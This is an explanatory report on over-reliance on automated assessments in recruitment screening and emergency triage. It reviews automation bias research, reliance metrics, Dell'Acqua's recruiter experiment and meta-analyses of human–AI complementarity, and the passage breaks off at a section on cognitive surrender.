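# Over-reliance on AI in hiring and clinical intake: judgement, intuition, empathy and staff training

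## Automated assessments and the people who act on them

An automated assessment is a score, ranking, flag or written recommendation that software produces about a person for someone who must make a decision. Recruiters use these assessments to choose whom to interview. Nurses use them at clinical intake, the first contact in care, when staff record each patient's symptoms and history and decide how urgently the patient needs attention (triage). Many of the tools are statistical models that turn a fixed set of data into a number. Some newer ones are large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer in fluent language, as ChatGPT does. An LLM can produce a page of reasons along with its recommendation.

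A person usually stays formally responsible for the outcome, and reviews or makes the decision before it takes effect. This arrangement is commonly called a human in the loop. Employers and clinics count on that person to notice when the software is wrong, but people often miss the error, or notice it and go along anyway. People working without software also make many mistakes that it would have prevented. Whether a person who makes the final decision improves it depends first on what data the software receives, what appears on the screen, and whether the person ever sees the case.

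### One job application

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) independently examines an unusually full record of automated screening from the vendor pymetrics. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On the pymetrics site, applicants play 12 or 16 games that the company built to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. The model uses their gameplay, not their CVs. If they apply to another pymetrics client within 330 days, the vendor reuses the stored results.

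For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 people who already hold the role from random profiles in its own database. Applicants receive a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how closely their gameplay resembles that of current staff. The output is "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it. Some employers instead see a red, yellow or green rating in their applicant-tracking software, or one of five tiers.

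On average, 41.8% of applications fall below the line. Bommasani and colleagues treat that as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read them all. At two minutes each, one recruiter would need 80 hours. They infer this from volume, since the data include the vendor's recommendations but not the employers' final choices. The inference probably fails for smaller pools, since earlier work they cite found that employers shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants the software had ranked in the bottom half.

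A person can change the outcome at a few points. The employer influences the scores mainly by choosing the 50 or more employees who serve as the model's pattern. Later, a hiring manager can open the file of someone with a low score. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, does not count the early choices as human involvement in a decision. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment, the ICO reasons that design happens long before anyone decides about a particular applicant.

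Automated assessments can also use inputs other than games. The ICO's *Key findings* describe tools that score CVs, written answers and interview transcripts, mostly before the applicant has dealt with a person. Employers also put yes-or-no "kill questions" at the start, such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK. The ICO regards these as fixed rules rather than decisions, because neither a person nor a system evaluates the applicant's information.

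### One patient

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a 2026 economic evaluation, examines a system that predicts critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and ordinary admission for patients arriving at American emergency departments. The system uses each patient's age, sex, means of arrival, five vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems, which a nurse routinely records on arrival. Several of the paper's authors work for Danaher, a medical technology company.

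The software then converts the probabilities into a level from 1 to 5, with 1 the most urgent. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose between 3, 4 and 5. Within seconds the nurse sees the level on her screen with a few sentences of explanation. The explanation is based on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. She can assign the recommended level or override it by choosing another. The level she enters shapes the patient's early care.

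The list of inputs doesn't include pallor, how a man is holding his arm, or what his daughter says at the desk, unless the nurse types it into the complaint. These are obvious examples of information she might have that the model lacks. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* describes a similar system in nine pilot emergency departments in Shanghai. The system takes vital signs directly from the hospital's records, analyses the text of the complaint, and recommends one of four levels.

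### Who sees the low scores

The triage nurse meets every patient, whatever the software recommends, so she can correct an error in either direction. In hiring, an employer may reject applicants who score below a set threshold before any recruiter can review them, as the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns. The recruiter can still catch a weak candidate with a high score, but she never sees a strong candidate with a low one, so care and training cannot help her correct that error. The employer won't find out about the mistake either, because it has no record of how the rejected person would have done in the job.

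Many employers believe that their hiring tools only support human decisions when the decisions are really automated. Most of the more than 30 employers the ICO spoke to said this of their tools, because managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager can see every candidate's colour rating and full answers, and has been trained to review all the scores. She reads the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button. It contrasts her with a recruiter who reviews every applicant's score and answers, with the CVs to hand, before deciding.

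The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes from cases like these that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. The ICO did not draw a random sample, so the finding can't be used to estimate how common this is, and it did not examine outcomes for applicants. The cases do show how staff with heavy caseloads can end up using automated assessments as a filter, even when the official process calls for a full review and nobody decided to change it.

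Health care uses filters too. A hospital may run a model over its outpatients and give staff a list of those at high risk. A patient who isn't on the list gets no follow-up call unless somebody notices her some other way.

### How widely employers and clinics use them

There is no good count of how many employers use algorithms in hiring. Bommasani and colleagues report that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants by algorithm, but they take the number from an earlier source. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the same researchers' summary for a general audience, repeats 90% without a source. For the UK, the ICO cites a survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals in which 37% automated rejections entirely, but the survey came from Zinc, a company that sells background checks. It seems safe to say that screening software is common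 at large employers with many applicants per post, but not to rely on any exact percentage.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a US federal brief, draws on the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, to which 51% of eligible hospitals responded. Of the 2,080 hospitals that gave a usable answer, 71% had predictive AI in their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier. Hospitals in a multi-hospital system were much more likely to use it (86%) than independent ones (37%).

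That 71% covers some tools that have little to do with clinical judgement, such as those that predict who will miss an appointment. Among the hospitals with any predictive AI, about 92% used it to predict the course of inpatients' health, 87% to identify high-risk outpatients and 45% to recommend treatments. Emergency triage is not among the uses charted in the brief. The systems in the 2025 review *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* ranged from early development to testing in live departments, so probably far fewer than 71% of hospitals use AI for emergency triage.

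In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 US hospitals had generative AI, which includes LLMs, in their health records, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to a JAMA Network Open analysis reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. The only figure for 2026 is weaker evidence. A market research firm polled executives at 120 health systems and found that 75% used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026).

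### The errors and where their names come from

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking and to discount evidence against it. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) follow earlier research and attribute two kinds of mistake to this bias.

A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. A hiring manager rejects a "red" candidate without reading his answers, which show that he can do the work. A nurse sends a grey, sweating patient to the waiting room at level 4 because the screen recommended it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A recruiter passes a "recommended" applicant to interview without noticing that he lacks the required licence, which the software did not check for. A nurse relies on an alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction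 to infection, and does not take a second look at a confused patient because the alarm has not sounded.

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong, so a commission error is an instance of it. It is easiest to recognise when the person had the right answer first, as when a nurse who would have chosen triage level 2 enters 4 after seeing the AI's recommendation, or an interviewer drops a good candidate after seeing his amber score. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right. For example, a manager might advance an applicant with a deservedly low score because they went to the same university, or a nurse might override a correct level 2 because the patient is chatting cheerfully. Appropriate reliance means being able to tell right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

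Much of this vocabulary comes from aviation and industrial control. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate. The operator is left with the hard parts and the task of monitoring the machine, which people do badly. The operator's own skill also fades without practice. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) later distinguished misuse of automation, which is over-reliance, from disuse, which is neglect of automation that would have helped.

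During the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka measured errors in flight simulations. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students who tracked a target, watched gauges and followed a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

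Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but missing 2.44 of six means 59%.) The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka put two people at the controls in half the sessions, and neither kind of error became less common.

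In the trade press, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the missed events as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. But students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If the aid had failed on 20 events and the students had kept the same habits, the advantage would have more or less vanished. Whether over-reliance does net harm therefore depends on how often the system is wrong as well as on how people behave.

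*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that professional pilots were also prone to over-relying on automation. Trying to make pilots feel accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this comparison was made after the fact and may only have identified people who were already careful. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared.

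When those students doubted the aid, they could check a gauge that was always right. Recruiters and triage nurses have no such gauge, and a recruiter learns how a hire turned out only months later, if at all.

The person is not necessarily the better judge. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarises a study in six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai system, where triage nurses and a model each predicted whether patients would be admitted. Across 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. The model also identified more of the patients who were admitted (70.8% against 64.8%). Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's brought no improvement, so the study found no complementarity, where a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone.

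Admission is a narrow test because it depends partly on a hospital's habits, which the model had learned from 1.8 million past visits. Predicting it is different from spotting the patient who will collapse in the waiting room. But the model's accuracy sets a standard for overrides. A model with that accuracy is right about six times in seven, so a nurse who overrides it on a vague feeling will usually make the prediction worse. She improves it only when she has reason to think this patient is an exception, based on something the model did not receive or handled badly.

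## Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

A triage log records the level the software recommended and the level the nurse entered, but not the level she would have chosen on her own, so nobody can tell from the log whether the software changed her decision or whether any change was for the better.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by asking people to answer twice. A participant studies a case and records an answer, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. Psychologists first used this method to study how people take advice from each other.

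### Answer, advice, answer again

When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved towards the advice as a share of the full distance:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a recruiter rates an applicant 40 out of 100, sees that the software gave him 60, and changes her rating to 55. She moved 15 of a possible 20 points, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the software, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its score. If her first rating had been 60, the formula would divide by zero, and we couldn't use the case to measure her reliance.

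The weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced the recruiter, not whether she was right to follow it. Hers is 0.75 whether the applicant deserved a 60, in which case she should have moved further, or a 40, in which case she should have kept her original rating.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates:

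- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person started wrong and the advice was right, the share where the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person started right and the advice was wrong, the share where the person kept the right answer.

The shortfall from 100% on the first rate measures under-reliance, and the shortfall on the second measures over-reliance. Both rates exclude cases where the advice matched the person's first answer, because in those cases we can't tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own answer.

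Schemmer and colleagues measured these rates in 200 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right about 86% of the time, but the researchers picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. One group saw only the AI's verdict. They corrected a wrong first answer after right advice in 29.59% of cases, and kept a right first answer despite wrong advice in 71.87%. A second group also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. They switched to right advice more often, at 38.87% (a difference on the edge of statistical significance), and kept right answers despite wrong advice about as often, at 69.45%.

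People in the first group kept their own answer in 71.87% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That is doubtful, because the same group also kept their answer in about 70% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. They seem to have mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. With the highlighted words, the gap between the two rates was wider but still small, at about eight points. Neither group's final accuracy was significantly better than what people had managed alone.

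### What agreement leaves out

Outside the laboratory, the easiest measure is how often people's decisions match the AI's recommendations. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's overconfidence affects their use of AI, calls this the agreement fraction. Even 90% agreement can't show that staff are rubber-stamping the recommendations. If a nurse and a model are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82% of cases even if the nurse never sees the model's recommendations.

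Agreement with a wrong recommendation doesn't prove over-reliance either, since the nurse might have made the same mistake alone. In that case the software failed to help her, which is a different problem from causing her to abandon the right answer. To separate the two, researchers need to record her answer before she sees the recommendation, or compare the choices people make with and without AI advice, as a University of Washington team did in an experiment on hiring.

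Asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice can itself affect how much they rely on it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may cling to an answer once they have given it, and that in many real jobs the advice is on the screen from the start. Recording an answer first is also a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. The standard experiment therefore probably understates how much people over-rely on AI at work.

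### Two reviewers and one hundred cases

Suppose two people review the same 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right on 80 of them. Because each case has only two possible answers, overriding the AI either corrects a mistake or introduces one.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 76 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 14 | 6 |
| Right overrides | 6 | 14 |
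| Wrong overrides | 4 | 20 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 74 |

Reviewer B looks much better than Reviewer A if you count only over-reliance, because she accepts 30% of the wrong recommendations and Reviewer A accepts 70%. But Reviewer A makes 82 correct decisions and Reviewer B makes 74, which is six fewer than the AI would have made alone.

B is at least as good as A at telling right advice from wrong. She follows right advice 45 percentage points more often than wrong advice, while A's gap is only 25 points. Schoeffer and colleagues compare a person's accuracy with the best and worst possible for someone who follows the AI equally often. On their scale from 0 to 1, B scores 0.70 and A scores 0.60. But B overrides the AI too often, 34 times when it has made only 20 mistakes. In yes-or-no cases, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Six of A's ten overrides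 are right, but only 14 of B's 34 are.

Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate how often a person can override a good AI and still match its accuracy. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, a person who follows fewer than 60 of its recommendations will always do worse than the AI alone, however well she chooses which ones to follow.

An employer or clinic that trained its staff only to accept wrong advice less often could easily turn Reviewer As into Reviewer Bs. Training therefore has to reduce over-reliance without leading staff to reject too much right advice, and how much is too much depends on two other things.

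One of them is how often the AI is wrong, as in Skitka's flight simulations. If both reviewers kept the same habits with an AI that was right in only 60 cases, A would make 69 correct decisions and B would make 73. They would make the same number of correct decisions if the AI were right about two-thirds of the time.

The other is how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that in all 20 of its mistakes, the AI marked an urgent patient as routine, and that wrong overrides only move routine patients up the queue. If missing an urgent patient does more than twice as much harm as moving a routine one up, Reviewer B is the better choice despite her lower accuracy. A hospital has to decide on that ratio before it can choose between the reviewers.

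Reporting only a single total can hide this trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how to present AI advice, measured how often people either followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. Adding written explanations raised this combined rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the higher total as a sign that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

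### A benchmark from decision theory

So far, following any wrong recommendation has counted as over-reliance. That seems unfair to a nurse who couldn't have known the recommendation was wrong. If a model is right in 95% of the cases that look exactly like the one in front of her, she should follow it, even though she will be wrong in one case out of 20.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, her own first answer and the AI's recommendation, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. She always picks the answer more likely to be right or, when some mistakes are worse than others, the one with the better expected result. The paper defines reliance as how often a person goes with the AI when its recommendation differs from their own first answer. People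 over-rely if they do this more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-rely if they do it less often.

An invented example shows why this helps. A nurse and a model each judge whether 100 patients need urgent care. They agree on 60 patients and are both right about 50 of them. They disagree on the other 40, where the model is right 30 times and the nurse 10 times. Alone, the nurse would get 60 right and the model 80.

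Suppose the 40 disagreements come in two kinds that the nurse could learn to recognise. In 28 ordinary cases, the model is right 27 times. In the other 12, the nurse has noticed something that the model doesn't receive, and she is right 9 times. The ideal decision-maker follows the model on the 28 and the nurse on the 12, which adds 27 + 9 correct answers to the 50, for a total of 86. Guo and colleagues call this the rational benchmark. Their baseline is the better of the two working alone, here the model's 80. Combining the nurse and the model can therefore correct at most six of the model's 20 errors per 100 patients.

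A real nurse can fall short of 86 in two ways. If she goes with the model in all 40 disagreements, she relies on it too often and gets 80. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall reliance loss. If she goes with the model 28 times but picks those 28 at random, she relies on it as often as she should but averages only 74. This shortfall, which comes from choosing the wrong cases, is discrimination loss.

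The random picker also shows how counting errors, the usual method, can mislead. She accepts 17 wrong recommendations, including 10 where she had made the same mistake herself, and rejects 9 right ones. That tally would suggest that she is over-reliant and should trust the model less. Yet if she can't learn to recognise the 12 unusual cases, she would do better to accept everything. Guo and colleagues describe the same contradiction in published research. People working with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they used it too little, but most of their losses came from accepting its mistakes.

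The remedy depends on which loss is bigger. Someone who misjudges the model's overall accuracy may only need to know its track record. Someone who knows the track record but misjudges when to rely on the model needs better information about each case, or a reason to look harder at it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments and found sources of loss in each that were missing from the original interpretations.

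However, their method requires each person's unaided answer and the correct answer for every case. A hospital can often find out later whether a patient was seriously ill. Employers don't learn how the applicants they reject would have performed, so in hiring the benchmark is mostly useful for experiments with made-up candidates.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Guo and colleagues use the performance of the person or the AI alone, whichever is better, as their baseline, which is also the test for complementarity. For a long time researchers often skipped this comparison and only checked whether people did better with AI than without it.

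In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. They put the 370 results on one scale using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

Combinations of people and AI outperformed people working alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. They did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, AI improved people's performance, but using only the person or only the AI, whichever was stronger, would have produced better results.

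The combinations did worse by 0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, although the gain in creation tasks rests on only 34 results and could have been chance. Screening applicants and setting triage levels are both decision tasks.

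An even larger split depended on who was better at the start. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person cost 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

- Spotting fake hotel reviews: people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%.
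- Identifying birds: people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That judgement would matter a great deal, because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied. The explanation is plausible, but the analysis can't confirm it because the tasks also differed in other ways. The pattern fits the Mount Sinai triage study, where the nurses' input did not improve on a more accurate model.

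Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, not generative systems such as LLMs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated their analysis with generative AI only, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The confidence interval for that loss (0.18 to 0.52) overlaps the earlier one, so there is no good reason to think the problem has got better or worse.

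The second number rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a test of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. In both analyses, results varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular tool in a particular clinic.

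The 2026 analysis found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This is a correlation, but it gives some support to rules that assign each case or subtask to one or the other, instead of having both make the whole decision. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helps. The two analyses disagree about explanations from the AI. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though this doesn't mean that the pair did better than the AI alone.

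There can still be good reasons to keep a person in the loop. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, in which case it may be enough for the person to do better with AI than without it. An employer might also want someone who can answer applicants' questions, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. But an employer that keeps a reviewer to make decisions more accurate needs evidence from its own cases that the reviewer does so.

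### Competing definitions

Anyone comparing studies of over-reliance has to check what each one counted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Ten measured only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice (the "traditional" view, in the review's terms). Ten used the two rates from Schemmer and colleagues. The other two measured how far the technology sways people for better or worse (the "dominance" view).

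The same act can have quite different names under the three views. Switching from a wrong answer to correct AI advice is appropriate reliance on the traditional view, and Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance. On the dominance view it is "beneficial over-reliance", even though the person ends up with the right answer.

The percentages vary as much as the names. Go back to the nurse and the model that disagree about 40 patients out of 100. The model is wrong about 20 patients. The nurse made the same mistake on 10 of them and was right about the other 10, and suppose that she gives up her right answer on 5. On the traditional view she has accepted 15 of 20 wrong recommendations, so her over-reliance is 75%. On the measure from Schemmer and colleagues she gave up 5 of 10 right answers, which makes 50%. Raees and Papangelis print a third formula in their own appendix, which divides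 by all the disagreements, and this gives 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. (The appendix also prints the weight of advice upside down. The recruiter who moved from 40 to 55 would score 1.33 instead of 0.75.)

Schemmer and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" only for cases where the person and the AI together outperform either working alone. By that definition, the people judging hotel reviews didn't show it. Most researchers, including Raees and Papangelis, don't set this condition.

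The experiments share other limits. Twenty of the 22 used laypeople or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Over-reliance rates from such studies are better treated as evidence of what increases or reduces reliance than as estimates of how often nurses or recruiters over-rely on AI.

Questionnaires cannot replace observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the system followed it more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so self-reported reliance explained about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Trust ratings can also be similar when behaviour differs. The two groups in the hotel experiment gave the AI almost identical trust ratings (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), although one group switched to correct advice more often.

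Over-reliance and under-reliance are even harder to count with LLMs, because a user may neither accept nor reject a recommendation. For example, a nurse may ask an LLM to summarise a patient's history, then correct two lines herself, ask it about a drug and write her own assessment. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of the work that the tool saved. The method is to record the steps a person takes with the AI and estimate how many an average person would have needed without it. If a task takes 6 steps with AI and would have taken 10 without it, the score is 0.4.

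In a test of the score, 20 freelance programmers had one hour for a task and another 20 had four hours. Earlier research suggests that people lean more on tools when they are in a hurry, and the one-hour group did score higher on average (0.45 against 0.31). Neither the share of AI-written code that people kept nor their own ratings of mental effort clearly separated the two groups. People with higher scores generally understood their finished code less well, but some of them understood it very well, apparently because they had used the AI to learn, so a high score isn't necessarily a bad sign.

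A nurse could score well on all these measures while slowly losing the ability to triage without the software. To detect this, Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, suggest testing people at intervals with the AI switched off and tracking how their scores change. So far they have tried this only in a computer simulation.

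## Why people accept wrong advice

A recruiter may follow a wrong score because she decided that checking it wasn't worth her time, because she checked it and found it convincing, or because she never formed a view of her own. An employer needs to know which reason applies, because rewarding her for accuracy should help in the first case but may do little in the others.

### When checking pays

Most checks find nothing wrong, so a person who wants to save effort has a reason to skip them. A check is worth making when:

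error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes a recruiter 4 minutes and catches half of the software's errors, and each error she misses takes up 60 minutes later, perhaps in interviews with an unsuitable applicant. If the software is wrong 20% of the time, a check saves her 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, which is more than the 4 minutes it takes. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves only 0.6 minutes. Checking saves her time overall only if the software's error rate is above about 13%.

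More accurate software can therefore lead to worse decisions. At a 20% error rate she checks everything, and 10 errors in every 100 applications get through. At 12% she stops checking, and all 12 get through. At 2% she doesn't check either, but only 2 get through. The problem arises when the software is accurate enough that she stops checking but still makes many mistakes.

The 60 minutes in this example are the recruiter's own time. When she wrongly rejects a good applicant, he loses the job and she probably never hears of it. If she counted his loss as 600 minutes, a check would be worth 6 minutes of her time even at a 2% error rate, but nothing in her working day makes her count it. The same applies to a nurse whose patient comes to harm after leaving her desk. Accepting advice without checking it may look careless, but it can be a sensible response to the consequences that the person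 checking would face.

### Dell'Acqua's model

Dell'Acqua formalises this reasoning in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each applicant is either good or bad, and the recruiter gains 1 for a correct decision. An AI with precision a gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1. Good applicants' scores follow the density a·s^(a−1), which makes high scores more likely, and bad applicants' scores follow a·(1−s)^(a−1), which makes low scores more likely. When a is 1, the score is pure noise, and as a grows, the two groups' scores separate.

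If a share p of applicants are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an applicant with score s is good:

P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can accept what the score implies or study the application, which takes effort C (less than ½). In the model, studying always reveals the truth, so it leaves her with 1 − C. She therefore studies an application only when P(good | s) lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the score is decisive enough that she accepts it.

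The table shows a case where half the applicants are good and studying an application costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth.

| AI's accuracy on its own | Applications she studies (of 100) | Wrong decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0 |
| 75% | 80 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 49 | 1.6 |
| 97% | 9 | 0.6 |

Dell'Acqua's main theoretical result is that accuracy falls and then recovers as the AI improves. The recruiter gains from every improvement, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses. An employer who cares only about the decisions is worse off with the 85% AI than with the 75% one, though in this example by less than one decision in 100.

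The result depends heavily on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua assumes this for simplicity and argues that the tension would remain in a more realistic model. But the recruiters in his experiment were right only about 72% of the time without AI. If a recruiter who studies an application is right 72% of the time, she should usually defer to an AI that is right 85% of the time, and her lack of effort does no harm.

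The model also assumes that the recruiter knows exactly how precise the AI is, and it leaves out the loss of skills through disuse. It counts only the recruiter's own losses, so it can predict when she will stop checking, but an employer or clinic can't use it to decide how much checking there should be.

### 181 recruiters and 44 résumés

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience and asked each to review 44 résumés for a software engineering job. He told them to judge only mathematical ability. Because he had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, he had a correct answer for every applicant. Recruiters clicked to open each part of a résumé, so he could record their clicks as well as their time. They earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

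He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI, with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, with one that was right about 85% of the time, or with a "perfect" one that reported the correct answer. The instructions stated how accurate their AI was. The recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, and learned after each whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which they received no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

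The figures below add Dell'Acqua's estimated differences to the averages for the group without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per résumé | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI "fell asleep at the wheel" and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. The evidence that they were less accurate is thin. The two groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). A gap appears only on a 10-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and that gap is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

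The difference in time is much clearer, but "asleep" is an odd word for it, because recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters with no AI. Those with the 75% AI took ten seconds longer. They didn't open significantly more of the résumé, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

Recruiters using the perfect AI overrode it in about 15% of their decisions and were wrong each time, although they had been told in the instructions that it was right in more than 99% of cases. A wish to avoid effort can't explain this, because following the AI every time would have been easiest and paid the most.

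Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI did about as well as it would have done alone, while those with the 85% accurate AI did more than ten percentage points worse than it would have. For simple prediction tasks like this one, he would rather remove the recruiters than try to make them more attentive. He also notes that recruiters with the better AI did slightly better than those with no AI, not worse, as Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says.

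Collins also points out that the instructions differed in more than the percentage. The better AI had made "a few" mistakes and the weaker one "some", and the company was "very pleased" with the better one and "pleased" with the weaker one. Any of these differences in wording might have made people more careful, and so might the practice round, in which the 75% AI would have made about two mistakes in eight and the 85% AI about one. Collins expects a repeat of the experiment to show the same differences in time and effort, but not in accuracy.

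The table shows that recruiters followed the 75% AI's advice in only 53% of cases, which is hard to explain. A recruiter who never saw the advice, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, would agree with it in about 61% of cases. Either the recruiters who saw the advice deliberately disagreed with some of it, or the measure counts something narrower than agreement.

The experiment supports the modest conclusion that people take more time when they have reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't give employers a good reason to buy a worse AI.

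### Cognitive surrender

A recruiter may decide whether an AI's advice is worth the effort of checking, but Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that people who consult a chatbot often don't make that decision. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, where someone hands over a defined task, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest.

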